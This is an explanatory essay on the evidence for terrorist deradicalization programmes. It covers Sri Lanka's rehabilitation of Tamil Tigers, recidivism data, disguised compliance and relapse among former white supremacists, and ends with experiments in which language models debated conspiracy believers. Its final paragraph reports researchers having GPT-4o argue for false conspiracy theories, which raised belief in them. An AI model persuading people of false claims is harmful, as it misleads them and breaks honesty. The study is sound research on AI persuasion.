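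*Processes of Radicalization and Deradicalization* (Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues, 2014) quotes a former member of ETA, an armed group that fought for Basque independence. "My way of thinking about the armed struggle hasn't changed in the least," the person said, but three years as a militant had been enough. People can also stay in a group after their beliefs change. A review of recent research by CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, found that disagreeing with a group is often not enough to make members leave. They also need a safe way out, and some fear violence from their former comrades.

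### What happens in a programme

*The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs* (Muibu, Vasaturo and colleagues, 2025) found 34 programmes in 22 countries that included some kind of psychological help. Tertiary prevention means work with people already involved in extremism. Published accounts named the therapy in only ten of the programmes. Norway and Sweden, for example, used cognitive behavioural therapy, and the Sabaoon centre in Pakistan taught participants to look at a question from several perspectives.

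Most programmes also offer practical help, such as schooling or job training. Kruglanski and colleagues call this implicit deradicalization, because it gives people something else to care about without attacking their ideology. In one Iraqi programme, detainees could hug their wives and children on family visits and give them money they had earned in detention. Explicit deradicalization challenges the beliefs directly. In Saudi Arabia, Yemen, Singapore and Indonesia, Muslim clerics debated the Qur'an with detainees and argued that it forbids violence against unarmed civilians.

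Western practitioners tend to be warier of such debates. Maiberg (2026) interviewed 12 of them in Europe and North America for *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes*. Those from secular backgrounds often avoided religion because they weren't sure they should interfere with a client's faith. Much of their work sounds like what friends do, such as going bowling with clients, carrying boxes on moving day and coming along to the employment office. Practitioners who were once extremists sometimes go further. One takes neo-Nazis to meet synagogue congregations, often in places of worship that the clients used to attack, and another orders DNA tests to show clients that their ancestry is mixed. Maiberg reports no evidence on whether either method works.

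### What counts as success

Horgan and Braddock (2010) complained in *Rehabilitating the Terrorists* that there was no agreement on what it would mean to reform a terrorist. Sixteen years later, Maiberg's 12 practitioners still disagreed. Two thought it a success if a client turned up and stayed in the programme. Others wanted clients to have a stable life and give up extremist thinking, while one accepted that clients might keep their views. One did not count it as a failure when a young man left for Syria, because his parents had asked for help too late. Half of the practitioners used no standard measure of their results.

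Maiberg would call a case a success only if the client has both disengaged and deradicalized. He would call disengagement alone "progress", because a person who still holds the ideology may return to violence. A programming guide published by CREST treats a change of attitude as one of several routes to disengagement. Both views have a good argument behind them, since beliefs can outlast the circumstances that keep someone peaceful, but a democratic state has much stronger grounds for stopping its citizens' violence than for correcting their opinions. A programme's success rate means very little unless we know which definition its staff used.

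Even "deradicalization" often refers to a narrower change than the word suggests. According to Kruglanski and colleagues, an ideology that justifies terrorism needs only a grievance, a culprit, and the conviction that violence is a right and effective response. They treat a harsh value system, such as support for stoning adulterers, as a separate matter. A programme can therefore succeed by their standards if it changes participants' belief about violence, even if they keep the grievance, blame the same culprit and retain most of their worldview.

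### What the reviews found

The most relevant review is *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs*, published in the *Journal for Deradicalization*. A search for work published up to 2019 found 11,836 studies, of which only 17 evaluated a programme well enough to include. Deradicalization was harder to carry out than disengagement and social reintegration, and less effective on average. Evaluators described education, job training and social activities as successful more often than religious teaching or online attempts to challenge an ideology. A screening of studies from 2020 to 2024 produced mostly similar findings.

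This is the best available answer to whether programmes change beliefs, and it is discouraging. But according to the review, even the 17 studies had serious weaknesses. The comparison may also understate the effect of work on ideology. Evaluators can easily see whether someone has found a job, but a change of conviction is hard to confirm and may go unrecorded. Staff may reserve religious debate for the most committed people, who would be the hardest to change by any method.

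A broader review gives some support to working on people's ideas. *Evaluations of countering violent extremism programs* (Charkawi, Dunn and Bliuc, 2024) covers 74 evaluations published between 2001 and 2020. According to the evaluations, 32% of the programmes were successful, 55% had limited success and 8% failed. Successful programmes tended to strengthen people's sense of belonging and trust, but religious mentoring and practice in critical thinking were also associated with success. Many of the programmes aimed to prevent extremism rather than reverse it, so the 32% isn't a success rate for deradicalization. Staff, their partners or the evaluators also largely decided what counted as success.

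CREST's review is more positive and concludes that programmes generally work, meaning that most participants report or show some benefit. It notes, however, that studies rarely had a comparison group. The strictest review, *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024), looked at programmes that assess each client and plan support around their needs. It accepted only experiments and strong comparisons as evidence of effectiveness, and no study qualified. It did find 47 studies of how such programmes operate, for instance how well agencies share information. *Evaluating Terrorist and Extremist Reintegration Programming* (McBride, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) used looser criteria, but only 37 of the 271 articles that looked relevant dealt directly with evaluating a programme.

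Deradicalization programmes look more effective when judged by weaker standards of evidence. Hardly anyone has tested them properly, so this doesn't show that they fail.

### The former Tamil Tigers

The best-known evaluation comes from Sri Lanka. The Tamil Tigers fought from 1983 to 2009 for an independent state for the island's Tamil minority. After defeating them, the government detained about 12,000 suspected members and sent them to rehabilitation centres.

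Kruglanski and colleagues, some of whom helped to evaluate the programme, write that its centres separated leaders from followers to break up the group's shared view of the world, and offered art, yoga and vocational training. Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* adds that successful Tamils, including businesspeople, athletes and film stars, acted as mentors. The programme included no religious debate because the Tigers' cause was nationalist. The evaluation was based on the theory that people join violent movements largely to feel that they matter, so a programme has to offer them another way to feel it.

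Webber, Chernikova and colleagues (2017), in *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists*, tested this in two studies. In the first, 490 detainees went through the full programme and 111 received a minimal version. At the beginning and end of a year, both groups answered five questions on support for violent extremism and 11 on feelings of shame, humiliation and insignificance. Support for extremism fell further in the group that had the full programme. In the second study, 179 former Tamil Tigers who had gone home were less extreme than 144 similar Tamils who had never fought. The former Tigers who stayed in touch with others from the group were more extreme than those who did not.

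This design is much better than most in the field because it has a comparison group and measures change over time. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions. In the early results Kruglanski and colleagues published, the comparison group came from a single facility, so other differences between facilities could have affected the answers.

The detainees also had strong reasons to give the answers the authorities wanted. According to IRIN's *Sri Lanka*, a news report on life after the war, former fighters had to complete rehabilitation to receive an amnesty and otherwise faced terrorism charges. *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka's Post-war 'Rehabilitation' Program*, a critique republished by the Tamil diaspora organisation Ilankai Tamil Sangam, points out that staff from the centres were present during the surveys. Fear alone can't easily explain why one group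 changed more than the other, since both were in detention. However, a year of classes and mentoring also teaches people which answers the authorities want.

Many detainees may never have been extremists. According to the critique, officials told people in the internment camps to give themselves up if they had spent even a day with the Tigers, and the Tigers had forced many of them to join. The government regarded only 1,351 of the detainees as leaders or as heavily involved in operations. This could explain the second study's results even if the programme had no effect, because people forced to join the Tigers had good reason to dislike them, perhaps more than neighbours who had never joined. The authorities also kept many former detainees under surveillance and visited their homes unannounced, which gave them reason to be careful when answering a questionnaire.

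It isn't even clear what the treatment was. A United Nations investigation named eight of the centres as places where detainees suffered abuses such as torture and sexual violence. In another survey, detainees recalled spending most of their time working or waiting for the next interrogation. *The Treatment of Former Combatants in Post-War Sri Lanka* (Satkunanathan, 2018) also describes violations from arrest until after release, based on interviews with former fighters, their families and lawyers. Webber and colleagues called the data collectors unaffiliated with the government, but the critique cites public sources that describe one co-author as an adviser to the rehabilitation programme and another as having led it. The critique is plainly hostile to the study, though most of its objections rest on facts that anyone could check.

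According to a review of prison programmes by XCEPT (2022), a research programme on conflict, there is good evidence that Sri Lanka's programme succeeded, but it followed a total military defeat and might not work elsewhere. That seems right, because people are easier to convince that armed struggle is pointless after they have lost. The questionnaire asked about support for violence, so a detainee who gave up on armed struggle but still wanted a Tamil state could count as deradicalized. The study is decent evidence that the programme changed what people said about violence, but weak evidence that it changed their deeper beliefs.

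### Why low reoffending proves so little

Few convicted terrorists seem to go back to terrorism. *The Terrorism Recidivism Study* (Hodwitz, 2019) found a rate of 1.6% for people convicted in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and *Overblown* (Renard, 2020) found a rate below 5% in Belgium. By comparison, American police rearrest more than 60% of state prisoners within three years of their release, although that figure covers every kind of crime.

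*Returning to the Fight* (Altier, Boyle and Horgan, 2021) found a much higher rate. It drew on the autobiographies of 87 former terrorists, more than half of whom had gone back after leaving. The studies measured different things, since a memoir may describe a quiet return to the group, while a court record shows only the offences that police discovered and prosecutors proved. People who publish memoirs have also probably had longer and more eventful careers than most, so the rate for terrorists in general is likely to be much lower.

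Webber and colleagues call low reoffending rates "potentially flawed" evidence that deradicalization works, though many advocates cite them as proof. In the years the American figure covers, federal prisons in the United States offered hardly any deradicalization programmes, so something else must have kept most of the offenders from reoffending. They may have grown older, lost touch with their group or known that the police were watching. CREST's review found that having children can lead extremists to avoid violence without changing their ideology.

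Low reoffending rates also make it hard to test a programme by counting offences. Suppose that 4% of released prisoners would reoffend without a programme and 2% with it. Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. Few countries have that many convicted terrorists to release. A programme could therefore halve reoffending without any evaluation being able to detect it, and 96% of its graduates would not reoffend even if it had no effect.

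### Telling the staff what they want to hear

If behaviour is weak evidence of belief, programmes can ask clients what they believe, but clients may lie, which practitioners call disguised compliance. In November 2019 Usman Khan, a convicted terrorist who had taken part in two British deradicalization programmes, killed two people at a conference in London on educating prisoners. A year later a gunman killed four people in Vienna. He had been attending a deradicalization programme after his early release from prison, and Austria's interior minister said that he had fooled it. The organisation that ran the programme replied that it had never considered him deradicalized.

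These cases show that deception or misjudgement can have terrible results, but not how common either is, because the public never hears about clients who pretended to reform and then lived quietly.

An incentive to lie also makes honest answers less informative. Suppose that half of the prisoners in a programme have really changed. All of these say so, and because early release depends on it, so do 80% of the others. (The numbers are invented.) Among those who say they have changed, the share who are telling the truth is

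0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%.

The parole board has learned almost nothing, since it could have assumed 50% without asking.

Practitioners disagree about whether counsellors should try to catch lies. Some fear that suspicion would destroy the trust their work depends on. Counsellors also might not be very good at it. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined the results of many experiments and found that people correctly tell lies from truth about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of Maiberg's interviewees thought that clients find it hard to trick someone who knows them well, which is one reason counsellors go bowling with them. That is plausible, because the experiments mostly involved strangers and short statements. Maiberg still concludes that practitioners need help making sure that clients aren't lying about their views.

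### When the old reactions come back

Former extremists who have no wish to deceive anyone can still feel drawn back to hatred. *Addicted to Hate* (Simi, Blee and colleagues, 2017) draws on interviews with 89 people who had left American white supremacist groups such as the Ku Klux Klan. All of them had rejected the movement, some more than ten years earlier. Yet 62 had felt urges to return to hatred or had relapsed in some way, and 35 compared hatred to an addiction. Only 15 said leaving had not been especially hard.

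Often the old reaction was brief. One participant in the study, Teddy, still got goose bumps when he saw a swastika in a war film. Brent, who had married an African American woman, couldn't stop listening to neo-Nazi rock, although he rejected the lyrics. Sometimes the whole former self seemed to return. Bonnie got into an argument over a fast-food order, shouted a racist insult and "white power" at the worker, and gave a Nazi salute as she left. She said she didn't usually do that any more.

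Carter's account is the most interesting on worldviews. He had belonged to an armed religious compound, and said that he learned to hate in less than two years and needed nine to unlearn it. Even after he had given up the movement's conclusions, he avoided the Bible for years because he could still read it only as the group did, which led to the same conclusions.

Simi and colleagues describe hatred as a default that people could override or repress but not completely erase. Their interviews can't establish that it is permanent. They found participants through personal contacts and through former extremists with a public profile, so we can't infer from the 62 out of 89 how common such relapses are. People were also recalling events from years before, and calling hatred an addiction can help them avoid responsibility for what they did, as Simi and colleagues acknowledge. Melanie, a former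 member of the American Nazi Party, predicted that white power music would bring back her old mindset within a week, but nobody tested her prediction.

Still, the cases are hard to explain if deradicalization only means changing one's mind. Brent and Carter appear to have changed both their stated beliefs and their behaviour, but part of their old outlook remained. A questionnaire about support for violence probably would not have detected it.

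### Persuading people who are free to leave

Prison programmes combine argument with job training, family visits and the hope of release, so nobody can tell what the argument itself achieved. Costello, Pennycook and Rand isolated the effect of argument much better in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024). They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory, such as one about the assassination of John F. Kennedy or the attacks of 11 September. Participants explained in their own words what they believed and why, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then answered their particular reasons over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

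Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average. Compared with the control group, the drop was about 16 points on the 100-point scale in the first experiment and 12 in the second. About a quarter of the believers ended below the midpoint of the scale. Two months later the effect had not noticeably faded. Belief in conspiracy theories the conversation had not covered also fell, though by much less. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

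These participants had little reason to pretend, since their freedom didn't depend on their answers and politeness towards a chatbot is unlikely to explain an effect that lasted two months. The result also counts against the idea that conspiracy theorists are generally immune to evidence. Many may never have heard a good answer to the specific points that convinced them.

But the conversations weakened beliefs far more often than they removed them, and about three quarters of the participants still leaned towards the theory afterwards. Belief in other conspiracy theories fell only a little, so participants mostly kept their general outlook. They were also volunteers in an online survey, and most of them would not lose their friends or sense of purpose by giving up a theory about Kennedy, as someone leaving the Tamil Tigers or a neo-Nazi group might. This may be why argument worked well in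 this study and poorly in the review of programmes for extremists.

Later experiments mostly confirmed the effect. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that it was about as strong when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so people were not simply deferring to a machine. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the conversations stopped working when they instructed the model to persuade people without facts or evidence.

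False claims can also change beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Arguing for a theory raised belief in it about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. A further conversation that corrected the false claims then reversed the increase.
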